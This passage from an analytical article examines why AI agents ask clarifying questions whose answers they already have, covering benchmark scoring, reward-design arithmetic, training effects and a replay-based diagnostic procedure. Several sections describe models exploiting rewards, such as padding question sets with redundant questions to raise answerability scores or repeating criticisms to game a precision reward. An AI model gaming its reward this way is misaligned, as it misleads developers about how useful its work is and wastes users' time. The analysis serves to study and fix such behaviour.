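| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 61% | 4.5 | 26% | 35% | 4.7 |

Between 43% and 74% of questions therefore missed every blocker. This figure may include faults other than redundancy, because the "irrelevant question" reply covers several. For example, one of the database tasks asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor races but gives no time limit. An agent that asks for the limit gets it. An agent that asks which season to count, when the request already names the season, is asking a redundant question and gets the reply "irrelevant question". An agent that asks how the racing teams feel about the limit gets the same reply. So does one that asks for more detail about the requirements in general, because the researchers count very broad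 questions as irrelevant even when they touch on a real gap. A question that covers two blockers can match only one of them.

The judge makes some mistakes. On pairs of questions and blockers that people had labelled, 97% of its matches were right and it found 91% of the true ones. If those rates carried over to whole questions, the true precision would be about 7% higher than reported, so 54% would become 58%, which is too small a difference to change the overall conclusion.

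Annotators also had to make sure that the answer to a blocker appears nowhere in the material the agent can read, so the first question to hit a blocker is never redundant. Anyone with the logs could therefore get a proper redundancy rate by running the context check only on the questions that missed a blocker. This would take little work, since agents asked between one and seven questions per task.

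Repeats are a more awkward case. As the formula stands, an agent that asks about every blocker twice would score 100% on both precision and recall, because each repeat still targets a blocker. The published averages suggest that this didn't happen. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per task, and 54.3% of them were relevant, which makes 2.44. It resolved 61.2% of an average of 3.99 blockers, which also makes 2.44. The two numbers agree within rounding for the other models too, in both kinds of task. Either the models almost never asked again about a blocker they had resolved, or the scoring program counts such repeats as misses. (The reward that Trinh and colleagues used for training does penalise them.)

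Agents with equal precision can ask very different numbers of wasted questions. On database tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had almost the same precision, at 55% and 54%. But Codex asked so few questions that less than half a question per task was wasted, compared with about two for Opus, and it left 86% of the blockers unresolved. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more than four wasted questions per task. The number of wasted questions probably matters more than precision to the person who has to answer them.

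The longer list of results includes newer models. GPT-5.5 had the highest precision on database tasks, at 69%, and reached 43% on software tasks, where Grok 4.20 reached 17%. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 had 43% precision on database tasks, down from 54% for Opus 4.6, and its recall was only two points higher. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and there is no good reason to assume that these rates apply to them.

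### Asking on after the answer is settled

In a longer exchange, an agent can also waste questions by continuing to ask them after it has the information it needs. A judge would struggle to say exactly when the agent has enough, so Huang and colleagues use puzzles for which a program can calculate that point.

One of their logic puzzles contains the rule that anyone who is plain and proud is smart, and the model has to find out whether Alice is smart. It can ask about one attribute per turn. Once it has learned that she is plain and proud, the rules and the replies imply that she is smart. If the model then asks whether she is weary, the program records over-questioning. The researchers vary how many facts the model needs, from one to three in the logic puzzles and up to four elsewhere.

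GPT-5 over-questioned in 58.5% of logic puzzles when it needed one fact and in 81.5% when it needed three. In the arithmetic problems, no model did so in more than 3% of runs. GPT-5-mini was tested on both, and its rate was between 71% and 79% in logic and at most 0.4% in arithmetic. Because the rate varies this much with the task, over-questioning can't be a fixed trait of the model. The models may find it harder to tell when a set of logical rules has settled the answer than when an equation has all its numbers filled in.

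These questions are unnecessary, but most of them probably don't ask for information the model already has. For example, the context doesn't state whether Alice is weary, but the model doesn't need that information. A high over-questioning rate is therefore poor evidence that a model overlooks information it was given.

The rate also favours models that give up early, because a model that never gathers enough information can't keep asking after it has enough. With three facts to find, Gemini 3 Flash over-questioned in 27% of runs, far below GPT-5. But Flash gathered enough information in only 40.5% of its runs, compared with 95.5% for GPT-5. Among runs where they had enough, Flash kept asking in 67% and GPT-5 in 85%, so most of the gap in their overall rates came from Flash stopping too soon. Models that asked more questions after they had enough information also tended to gather enough more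 often, with a correlation of 0.67 on the hardest puzzles. An evaluator who simply rewards short exchanges may therefore choose a model that guesses.

None of this gives a rate of repeated queries, and the researchers' list of measures doesn't include one. Their notation would make it easy to add. They already strip duplicates from the list of queries before they calculate how many of the necessary facts the model found. If a model makes T queries and u of them are different, the share of repeats is

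1 − u/T.

Another of their measures, the share of queries that target a necessary fact, counts duplicates, so a model could raise its score by asking for the same useful fact again. In the medical tasks, the researchers tell the simulated patient to answer a repeated question as if it were new. This makes repeats easier to measure because the log records them and the conversation continues undisturbed, but a real patient would probably remark on the repetition.

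In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored whole conversations about ambiguous questions, such as who starred in the film Red Dust, when more than one film has that title. A model earns 1 point for settling on the meaning the simulated user had in mind. It loses points for the length of its messages and for various faults. Regret is the difference between the model's score and that of a planning program that works with the same set of possible questions.

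The penalty used by Ta and colleagues counts redundant clarification as a fault, but they use the term for any question asked after the user's meaning is effectively clear. The penalty also covers questions that don't help to separate the possible readings, failure to answer within five turns, and vague or contradictory replies from the user, which aren't really the model's fault. There is no separate rate for redundancy. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both found the right reading about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 needed 1.2 turns of questions on average and Scout 2.1, and Scout's average penalty was more than six times as high. Scout's extra turn gave its users almost no benefit, though the penalty alone doesn't show whether Scout was repeating questions, asking ones that led nowhere, or going over a point the user had already cleared up.

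The same model asks more when the user is less helpful. Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged 1.1 turns with a cooperative simulated user, 2.0 with a vague one and 2.3 with one who sometimes contradicted earlier replies. Any comparison between agents therefore has to hold the user's behaviour fixed. With a vague user, many second requests are legitimate, so counting every similar question as a repeat would penalise the agent for the user's vague answers.

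### Why the mix of requests matters

Ordinary use differs from benchmarks built out of incomplete requests, and the difference can turn a tolerable error rate into a nuisance.

Suppose 16% of the requests an agent receives are ambiguous, and it asks a question on 87.3% of those and 26.0% of the clear ones (both rates come from a study discussed below in connection with training). Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask a question on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones. That is about 358 requests in all, and 61% of them needed no question.

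In general, let a be the share of ambiguous requests, h the asking rate on them and c the clear-query asking rate. The share of asked-on requests that needed no question is

(1 − a)c ÷ [ah + (1 − a)c].

On a test set with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests, the same agent's share would be 23%, which greatly understates the problem for its users at work. To bring the share down to 10% when 16% of requests are ambiguous, the developer would have to cut c from 26% to about 1.8% while keeping h the same. A test with only a few dozen complete tasks couldn't confirm that an agent had met such a demanding target.

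The 61% is again an upper bound on redundancy. It counts requests rather than questions, and some questions on clear requests will be about things the user never mentioned. But when a request contains everything the agent needs, there are few sensible things left to ask about, and much of what the agent does ask for is probably already in the text.

### A short protocol

A developer who wants a usable figure could proceed as follows.

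1. Collect tasks that agents can finish without asking anything, and make a shortened copy of each by deleting one detail. Run the copies without a question tool and keep those on which agents fail. Read them through for nonsense left behind by the deletion.
2. Run both versions several times with the same optional question tool. Mention the tool in the instructions, but don't hint that something may be missing.
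3. Give the simulated user the complete task, fix its manner, and let it answer repeated questions normally.
4. Label the questions and correct the result with a human sample, by the methods described above.
5. Report redundant questions both per question and per trial, with silent trials included. Add the clear-query asking rate, the number of repeats, and precision on the incomplete tasks. Give the success rate on the incomplete tasks next to them, because an agent that never asks would otherwise look perfect.
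6. Estimate the share of incomplete requests from real use, and recalculate the figures for that mix.
7. For margins of error, resample whole tasks rather than single trials, since three attempts at one task tend to go the same way. If 100 independent complete tasks produce no redundant question at all, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

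## How training teaches agents to ask for known facts

Training can teach an agent to ask redundant questions even though its developers don't want it to. When the training uses a reward, this habit can form in four steps.

1. The developers want the model to ask when information is missing, so they reward questions that have some desirable property, for example that the user can answer them.
2. For each practice request, the model writes several alternative sets of questions, and a few happen to contain a redundant one.
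3. The redundant question is the cheapest way to earn the reward. To write it, the model only has to turn a sentence it has read into a question, and the user always has the answer. To ask about a missing fact, the model must notice the gap, and even then the user may not know.
4. Sets with redundant questions therefore score well more reliably, and training makes the model more likely to write such questions again.

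A reward can teach an agent to ask for facts it already has only if the reward doesn't check the question against the agent's context. Published rewards differ on this, and some give the agent no benefit for redundant questions. Reward is not the only cause, because the clearest report of the habit describes a model that had so far been trained only by imitation.

### Imitating good questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues made their 3,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning by having DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, remove information from real bug reports, list what was missing and turn each gap into a question. They then dropped questions that mentioned things named only in the full report. After training on these examples, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, often asked about details the report already gave. It also reused stock questions instead of writing ones specific to the report.

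The researchers give no rate for this, but the next stage of training strongly suggests that it was high. Reinforcement learning began with a check that rejected any set of questions in which more than half were redundant, and at first most of the model's sets failed. The fine-tuned model asked only 1.5 questions on average on the test reports, so failing the check would usually mean that every question in the set was redundant.

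The habit probably comes from the way fine-tuning works rather than directly from the example questions, which were supposed to ask only for missing details. Fine-tuning makes each word of an example more probable after the words before it. Suppose 60 of 100 example reports lack the Python version, and the example questions ask for it in exactly those 60. A model that ignores the report and asks for the version 60% of the time matches the overall frequency, but it also asks in about 24 of the 40 cases where the report states the version. Checking the report first would match the examples more closely, but that is harder to learn than the frequency, and fine-tuning never shows the model a redundant question marked as a mistake.

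The examples also don't show how anyone established that the answers were missing. DeepSeek-V3 could compare the full report with the shortened one, but Qwen3-8B received only the shortened report and the finished questions, so it learned what good questions look like without seeing that comparison.

The fine-tuned model's questions helped the coding agent only a little. The agent solved 24.2% of 250 test reports with them and 22.4% without any questions, a difference of four or five reports. Yet the model's answerability score was 0.382, slightly above GPT-5's 0.369, so a developer who watched only that score would not have known how little the questions helped.

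A second case comes from Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*. They removed details from exam and mathematics problems, listed the details a model would need to recover, and let it question a simulated user. They counted how often a model asked at least one more question after recovering everything on the list. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 0.3% before training and 11.1% after fine-tuning on example dialogues. Part of the rise occurred because the fine-tuned model had more chances to ask an extra question, since it recovered the whole list in 58% of cases, compared with about 21% for the untrained model. Among only those cases, the rate still rose from roughly 1% to 19%. As with over-questioning in the logic puzzles, the extra questions are not necessarily redundant.

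Imitation does not always have this effect. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned another Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 clarification dialogues. The model then asked no questions on their main test, even when the request was ambiguous. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), fine-tuning on synthetic conversations lowered GPT-4o's score on a writing task from 0.51 to 0.47, but a version trained on real brainstorming and meeting data scored 0.57.

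The amount of training data may also matter. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) trained a model to ask questions about everyday moral situations, then used a program to look for the answer to each question in the situation's description. If the program found an answer, the question was considered uninformative, which roughly means redundant. The model's questions became steadily more informative as the training set grew to about 5,000 situations with five questions each. Qwen3-8B's 3,000 examples may have been too few.

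### Credit for any question the user can answer

For reinforcement learning, Vijayvargiya and colleagues wanted questions that a real user could answer, and one part of their reward is the share of questions whose answers appear in the full report:

answerability reward = answerable questions ÷ all questions.

The researchers saw the flaw in using this alone. It checks only the full report, so every redundant question counts as answerable.

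A set of three redundant questions scores 3/3, or 1, because all three get answered. In the researchers' tests, about 37% of questions were answerable, both for GPT-5 and for their finished model. If questions that seek missing information succeed at that rate, a set of three gets 1.1 answers on average, for a score of 0.37. If the three also succeed or fail independently, they match the redundant set's score only when all three succeed, which happens about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

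In this study, the model wrote eight sets of questions per report, and training favoured each set according to how far its reward was above the average for the eight. Suppose one set is redundant and the other seven are honest and have success rates close to 37%.

| Set of three questions | Number of sets | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All redundant | 1 | 1.00 | +0.54 |
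| Honest, two answered | 2 | 0.67 | +0.21 |
| Honest, one answered | 4 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Honest, none answered | 1 | 0.00 | −0.46 |

Training pushes the model towards the redundant set more than twice as strongly as towards the best honest sets. It also pushes the model away from the four sets that obtained one new fact each, even though these are more useful to the coding agent than the set that obtained none.

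A model that already has good questions can also raise its score by adding redundant ones. If one of its three honest questions is answerable, the set scores 1/3, or 0.33. Adding one redundant question raises the score to 2/4, or 0.5, and adding three raises it to 4/6, or 0.67. Rewarding questions about important subjects would not remove the incentive, because redundant questions can be about important subjects too. For example, "What exit code does the build return?" is about the error, the kind of information most closely associated with success in this study.

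Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that without their redundancy check the model rephrases stated information as open questions, and they give the exit-code question as an example. They argue well that this incentive exists, and the arithmetic leaves little doubt about its direction. But their tabulated experiments remove only the answerability and relevance checks, so they have published no figure for how many redundant questions the incentive produces.

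A related task provides some evidence that models find shortcuts of this sort. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to criticise answers and rewarded for covering the points that human critics had made. The model learned to write far too many criticisms. When the researchers also rewarded precision, the model repeated identical criticisms after long training, and its judgements got worse. The researchers had to tell the scoring model to look for repetition.

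Other rewards can encourage other kinds of useless question. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply changes the agent's likely next action. *InfoPO* warns in its appendix that a model could exploit this with broad openers such as "Could you tell me more?", which draw long replies. A redundant question should score poorly under this reward, because a reply that repeats a known fact is unlikely to change what the agent does next.

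### How many misses one hit pays for

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on tasks from their benchmark, using a reward function that never intentionally gives points for a redundant question but deducts few for one. Each task has built-in gaps, called blockers. A question that targets a blocker earns 0.3, while one that is irrelevant or repeats a question about a resolved blocker loses 0.1. The agent's material never contains a blocker's answer, so a question the material already answers loses 0.1 unless the judge model makes a mistake.

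Let p be the chance that a question hits an unresolved blocker. Its expected reward is

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1,

which is positive when p is above 25%. In general, if a hit earns g and a miss costs c, asking pays when p is greater than c ÷ (g + c).

The true threshold is lower because the agent also receives a final reward equal to the share of blockers it found. With four blockers, each new one it finds adds 0.25 to that final reward.

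| Reward | A new hit earns | A miss costs | Asking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per question only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| With the final reward, 3 blockers | 0.63 | 0.10 | 14% |
| With the final reward, 4 blockers | 0.55 | 0.10 | 15% |
| With the final reward, 5 blockers | 0.50 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Per question only, equal penalty | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |

On a task with four blockers, one new hit makes up for five misses. An agent that followed this incentive exactly would keep asking until its next question had only a 15% chance of success.

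Whether the reward encourages redundant questions depends on whether the agent can tell that it already has the answer. If it knows that the log contains a time limit, p is close to zero and asking for the limit loses 0.1. If it has read thousands of lines and cannot tell whether one of them gave the limit, asking may still have a positive expected reward. Searching the log again would be better for the user, but it earns no direct reward.

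A model that rarely asks gives reinforcement learning few successful questions to reward, so Trinh and colleagues encouraged asking by making the penalty for a miss smaller than the reward for a hit. With an equal penalty and no final reward, a model whose questions hit a third of the time would learn to stop asking. Their reward doesn't always favour asking, though, because an agent that asks nothing earns zero, while one whose questions all miss earns a negative total.

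Training raised both precision and recall on held-out tasks, 30 for software and 30 for databases. The light penalty for misses therefore did not increase the share of the model's questions that missed. The number of misses per task could still have risen if the model asked more questions.

### A bonus for asking about ambiguous requests

The reward in the study by Li and colleagues depends on a label for the whole request. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial documents in PACIFIC, a benchmark in which 16% of requests are ambiguous. In one example, the user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019.

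The basic reward is the match between the model's final answer and the correct one. The researchers added a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask.

| Request | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

They also added a reward for information gain. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the more the reply raises that probability, the larger the reward for the question. They then trained versions without one or both additions and tested them on 1,952 requests.

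| Added to the basic reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The bonus made the model ask almost five times as often on clear requests, even though it penalised those questions. The amounts in the bonus table help to explain why. If the model thinks a request is ambiguous with probability q, its expected bonus is 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) for asking and −0.3q for not asking, so asking is better whenever q is above one third. The model earns nothing for correctly not asking on a clear request. If it earned +0.3, the threshold would be one half, so the missing reward makes the model lean towards asking when it is unsure.

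Changing the size of the bonus does not move this threshold, because every amount in the table scales with it. The experiments are consistent with this, as the share of clear requests on which the model asked did not rise steadily with the amounts. It was 17.5% with amounts of 0.1, 26.0% with 0.3 and 18.8% with 0.5. However, the calculation leaves out the other rewards, and each figure comes from a single training run.

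Rewarding information gain had almost no effect by itself on how often the model asked questions about clear requests, but when combined with the bonus, the rate rose from 16.7% to 26.0%. One possible reason is that the information-gain reward can offset the 0.3 that the model loses for asking about a clear request. A reply earns that much if it makes the correct answer 2.7 times as probable. A reply that repeats a known fact should earn nothing, unless the fixed copy of the model that estimates this probability overlooked the fact the first time. Repeating the fact would then raise the estimate and reward the question. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they rescale the two rewards separately during training, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide.

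On ambiguous requests, the model earns the same 0.3 bonus whatever it asks. Asking for the company's name when the document gives it earns the same bonus as asking about the missing year. Any difference in reward has to come from the match with the correct answer and the information gain. Removing information gain made the questions less useful, and the answer score on requests where the model asked something fell from 0.768 to 0.700.

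The earlier calculation, in which an agent asked questions about roughly 218 clear requests out of 1,000, used the version with both additions. With the same mix of requests, the version with only the bonus would ask about 140 clear requests, and the version with neither addition would ask about 29. The version with both additions also had the highest answer score, so a developer who chose a model by its answers would pick the one that asks about clear requests most often.

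The same rewards, including this bonus, did not cause heavy over-asking in other starting models. Gemma-2-9B asked on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, and Zephyr-7B asked on 71.2% and 4.4%. Those models may be better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones, or the 26% may partly reflect an unlucky run.

Counting questions about "clear" requests is also an imperfect way to measure redundant questions, because a request labeled clear may still lack needed information. When Li and colleagues tried their model on ordinary trivia questions, it was asked who had won an Oscar "this month" and replied by asking for the year. This was reasonable, because the context did not give the date.

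### When answering early costs more than asking

Zhao and colleagues penalise useless questions, but penalise early answers more heavily. Their judge model scores each turn before the last as follows.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Asks, but about none of the listed details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the listed details | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1.0 |

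On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and another question loses 2. If these rewards simply add up, a useless question on the second-to-last turn followed by a wrong answer totals −1.8, which is better than the −2.0 for answering at once. So on the second-to-last turn the model should ask a question even if it has no idea what to ask about. The penalty for asking on the last turn stops the model from asking forever, but doesn't encourage it to finish sooner.

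The printed formula can even reward a redundant question. The judge marks which listed details the model asks about in its latest turn, and the formula makes no exception for details the user has already supplied. A model that has been told a patient's age could ask for it again and receive another 0.8. The formula also makes no exception for a model that has everything it needs and answers before the last turn. The training program may have handled these cases more sensibly than the formula implies.

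The effect was smaller than the formula suggests. After reinforcement learning on problems with missing details, the model asked an unnecessary further question in 3.0% of cases, compared with 0.3% before training and 11.1% after fine-tuning. It also recovered all the listed details more often than the original or fine-tuned model. In this study, imitation produced more needless questions than a reward that penalized them relatively lightly.

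The researchers trained another version of the model on requests that contain a false claim, which the model has to correct before answering. On such requests, it asked an unnecessary question in 46.3% of cases, up from 0.8% before training. In their worked example, a user asks about metformin, a diabetes drug, but describes its mechanism wrongly. The assistant corrects the mistake and then asks the user to confirm that the question is about metformin. This is partly understandable, since the mechanism the user described belongs to a different group of drugs. But the user had named metformin three times, and the assistant could have corrected the claim and answered in the same message.

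Both trained versions also answered fewer clear requests directly. On IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions for agents, the original model handled 100% of clear tasks without asking a question, compared with 62.5% for the version trained on missing details and 50% for the version trained on false claims. These percentages are weak evidence because all the published rates for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the test had only eight such tasks. The drops would then amount to three and four tasks. Zhao and colleagues treat the change as a cautious bias that a developer can adjust, and they prioritize correct answers and recovered details.

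### Question budgets for household robots

A developer can set a budget of questions that an agent may ask without penalty. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to fetch one particular object after a vague request such as "bring the cup". The robot explores the rooms and can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's colour, size and location.

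The robot earns a reward of 10 for completing the task and 2.5 for each intermediate goal. It can also earn up to 1 in total for useful questions, split across the number the task requires, so asking extra questions doesn't increase the total. It loses 0.01 for every step and a further 0.05 for every question beyond the budget. The researchers set the budget at the minimum number of questions the task requires, or at one, two or four more than that.

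Questions within the budget carry no penalty of their own, even if they are irrelevant. Suppose the robot has found four cups, all on the same table, and asks whether the right one is on the table. The question is redundant because the answer follows from what the robot has already seen. The robot earns nothing by asking, but within the budget it loses only 0.01 for the step and some time.

That delay matters more than the penalty for exceeding the budget. The training method discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so delaying a success reward of 10 by one question lowers its value by up to 0.1. Ignoring the smaller rewards, a wasted question lowers the total reward by at most about 0.11 within the budget and 0.16 beyond it. So even an over-budget question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points.

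When its question budget was set to the minimum needed, the robot asked 2.6 times that many questions in unfamiliar rooms and completed 89.8% of tasks. A version trained only by imitation asked 1.5 times the minimum and completed 48.2%. These counts include useful, irrelevant and redundant questions, so they do not show how much of the excess was redundant.

Without the reward for useful questions, a robot trained only on intermediate goals asked more questions, 3.8 times the minimum, and completed fewer tasks, 34.9%. A robot rewarded only for completing the task, with the small penalty per step, asked nothing and never succeeded. When Ramrakhya and colleagues raised the budget, success increased, but so did the number of questions relative to the minimum.

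## Finding out whether the agent missed the fact or asked anyway

An agent that asks for an exit code the user has already given may have overlooked it, or it may have noticed it and asked anyway out of habit. The user sees the same question either way, but the two problems need different fixes. Helping the model search its context won't stop an agent that asks regardless of what it finds.

Calling repeated requests "information loss", as Bogavelli and colleagues do, can prejudge whether the agent lost the information, because a voice agent that asks for a detail again might still have produced it correctly if prompted.

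### Five explanations for one question

Suppose an agent asks "Which Python version are you using?" although the user's build log gives it as 3.9. Any of these could have happened:

- The log never entered the context. The agent saw the file's name without opening it, or a search program that picks passages for the model picked others.
- The software around the agent removed the log to save space, or replaced it with a summary that omits the version.
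- The log was in the context, but the model did not find the line.
- The model found the line but did not rely on it, perhaps because the log is old or another file says 3.11.
- The model had the version and asked anyway, because its training or its instructions favour asking.

Someone who reads only the chat cannot tell whether the log was never opened or had been deleted, so anyone diagnosing the problem has to rule out both before blaming the model.

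Agents sometimes ask for a fact because they missed it, and sometimes ask even though it is in their context. The 2026 study *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* shows how a fact can fail to enter the context. When researchers split complete questions into several messages with the same overall meaning, the search program found different passages, and answers were worse on average with every search method they tried.

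*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) suggests how much a model loses when software cuts the history. One of its tests uses LongMemEval, a set of questions about chat histories that span many sessions. With only the most recent part of the history, the Qwen, Llama and GLM-4 models answered between 7.6% and 16.0% of the questions correctly. With a hybrid method of choosing what to keep, they reached 42% to 45%. A Mistral model scored 66.4% from the recent part alone, so the effect of cutting depends heavily on the model. No model exceeded 38% when given the whole history, so the models probably missed some facts they had been given.

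### A diagnostic procedure

The procedure replays the agent from the moment just before it asked its question, changing one thing at a time.

1. Check that the fact was in the context. Search the exact text of that call, after any shortening. If the fact is missing, search the earlier calls too. A fact that appears there and then disappears points to deletion, and one that appears nowhere never entered the context.
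2. Run the self-answer test. Give the same model the same context and its own question, and tell it to answer from the text or reply "I don't know".
3. Make the fact easier to find. Move it to the end of the context, take out unrelated material, or add a note that quotes the line.
4. Have the user vouch for the value, for example with "That log is from today and the version is right".
5. Remove the invitation to ask. Delete any instruction that encourages questions, but leave the question tool in place.
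6. Compare how often the agent asks the same question under each change and with nothing changed.

The replay with nothing changed is essential because the evaluator has picked moments when the agent asked. A model's output varies from run to run, so the agent would not repeat some of those questions on a second attempt anyway. Without this baseline, even a change that had no effect would look like an improvement.

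The two-pass check that Vijayvargiya and colleagues use in training is similar to the self-answer test, except that a larger model answers the smaller model's questions. If the larger model succeeds, we know that the report contains the answer, but not whether the smaller model could have found it.

A correct answer can also be a guess. Huang and colleagues note that on MediQ, a medical benchmark, a mid-sized model answered roughly 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete information it started with. The evaluator should therefore repeat the self-answer test with the fact deleted. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases with the fact and a share *g* without it, the share in which it really found the fact is about

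(a − g) ÷ (1 − g).

A model can pass the test even if it overlooked the line with the Python version when deciding what to ask, because only the test question pointed it to that information. Quoting the line helps to separate the two explanations, since an agent that had overlooked it should stop asking, while one that asks from habit should continue.

Some of the changes need their own controls. Removing material changes both the length and the content of the context. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this by replacing a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and in a second version repeating the word until the text was as long as the original. Quoting a line also needs a control, because any added note might make the agent more careful. Quoting an irrelevant line shows how much of the effect comes from the note alone.

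It is safest to use only the agent's first question about each fact, because the user's answer may conflict with the task. The context then contains two values, and a second question may be reasonable. In *PersonaCUABench*, a benchmark of agents that operate a web browser, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that 9% of the simulated user's answers conflicted with the task.

### How much the invitation matters

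An instruction to ask can lead a model to ask more questions, however well it reads. In the same set of trials, Pu and colleagues varied how they described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It asked 124 questions when the user was a busy executive, 241 when the user was working on other things but available, and 266 when the user was sitting with the agent and had told it not to guess. The task texts were identical, so the number probably didn't double because the model had trouble finding facts in them. The counts include useful questions and don't show how many of the extra ones were redundant.

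Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the models they compared different prompts. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano had to "generate a limited number of targeted clarification questions" in a numbered list, while the prompt for CLARITI, the model the researchers trained, asked for questions "if any". On the Matplotlib report, GPT-5 Nano wrote redundant questions and CLARITI asked nothing. The researchers attribute CLARITI's silence to their training reward. They may be right, but GPT-5 Nano's prompt did not give it the option of asking nothing. Running both models with both prompts would show whether the prompt explains the difference.

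### Reading the results

| Cause | Fact in the context? | Self-answer test | When a note quotes the line | When the invitation is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never entered the context | No, nor in earlier calls | Fails | Stops asking | Little change |
| The software cut it | No, but in an earlier call | Fails | Stops asking | Little change |
| The model could not find it | Yes | Fails | Stops asking | Little change |
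| The model did not look | Yes | Passes | Mostly stops | Some change |
| The model did not rely on it | Yes | Passes, perhaps with a reservation | Asks until the user vouches for it | Little change |
| Habit | Yes | Passes | Keeps asking | Stops if the instructions were to blame, continues if training was |

Real agents will rarely match one row exactly, because several causes can operate at once. The size of each change therefore matters more than whether a change occurs.

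The numbers in this example are invented. For each of two agents, an evaluator collects 100 moments when the agent asked for a fact already in its context, and replays each moment ten times under each condition.

| Condition (all figures invented) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-answer test, correct | 91% | 48% |
| Self-answer test with the fact deleted, correct | 4% | 5% |
| Asks again, nothing changed | 70% | 70% |
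| Asks again, fact moved to the end | 66% | 34% |
| Asks again, note quotes an irrelevant line | 68% | 67% |
| Asks again, note quotes the right line | 58% | 12% |
| Asks again, user vouches for the value | 55% | 11% |
| Asks again, invitation removed | 21% | 57% |

The agents look identical in the unchanged replay. A can find the fact in about 91% of cases after the correction for guessing, and quoting the right line reduces its questions by only 10 percentage points more than quoting an irrelevant one. Removing the invitation reduces its questions by 49 points. A mostly asks from habit, mainly because of its instructions. The remaining 21% may come from training.

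B's main problem is missed facts. It can find the fact in only about 45% of cases, and moving the fact to the end halves the number of questions it asks. But quoting the right line stops about four fifths of its questions, which is more than the 55% of cases where it could not find the fact. So in roughly a quarter of cases, B could have found the line but probably had not looked for it.

Before permanently deleting A's invitation, the evaluator should also replay moments when A asked for facts that really were missing. If those questions drop just as sharply, A is asking fewer questions overall but is no better at recognizing what it already knows.

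### The evidence from short bug reports

The clearest published case of redundant questions involves texts so short that details would be hard to miss. Vijayvargiya and colleagues capped the input at 1,024 tokens during training, so the details their fine-tuned model kept asking for were somewhere within about 750 words.

Good models almost never fail to find a fact in a text of that size. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on recall, and each answered between 98% and 100% of the questions correctly at lengths of 2,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. The five included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash, which are far more capable than Qwen3-8B, the model Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained, so these results are only indirect evidence about that model.

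The order in which that model improved also suggests that it had been asking out of habit. During 200 steps of reinforcement learning, it first learned to avoid redundant questions, then to vary its questions, and only afterwards to ask more answerable and relevant ones. The researchers explain that a model can check its own context for a stated fact but has to work out what a user might know beyond the text. If the model had been unable to find facts in its context, it would have had no easy way to tell which of its questions were redundant.

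The order in which the skills improved is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reward partly imposed it. A set of questions that failed the redundancy check earned nothing for answerability or relevance, so those scores could not rise until the model passed the check. The same order could have appeared even if all the skills were equally hard to learn. But the reward could not guarantee that the model would pass the check, so its early success is more informative than the order.

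CLARITI might have passed the redundancy check without reading reports more carefully. A request for a screenshot is seldom redundant, whatever the written report contains, and CLARITI did ask for screenshots in the Sphinx example. The reward for variety discourages such stock questions but may not eliminate them. CLARITI ended up asking twice as many questions per report as the fine-tuned model, so it did not pass by asking fewer questions.

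Vijayvargiya and colleagues do not say whether they cut reports that exceeded the length limit or left them out. If they cut them and the judge read the full versions, some of the "redundant" questions were about text the model never received. This is unlikely to explain most of the redundant questions, because if it did, the model would have struggled to learn which questions to avoid.

On balance, habit or a failure to look explains these questions better than an inability to find facts does. Several results would count against that reading:

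- The fine-tuned model fails the self-answer test on its own redundant questions.
- It asks more redundant questions about longer reports, or mostly about facts in one part of a report.
- Quoting the right line stops the questions, while removing the invitation makes no difference.

If CLARITI started asking for stated facts again when the same report appeared inside a long log, the interpretation would hold only for short texts. The researchers have released their code and data, so the self-answer test would take little work to run.

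### How well current models find facts in long inputs

An agent several hours into a job reads far more than 750 words. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models used a passage best when it was at the start or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. Chroma, a company that sells search software for AI applications, later tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that their performance became less reliable as inputs grew.

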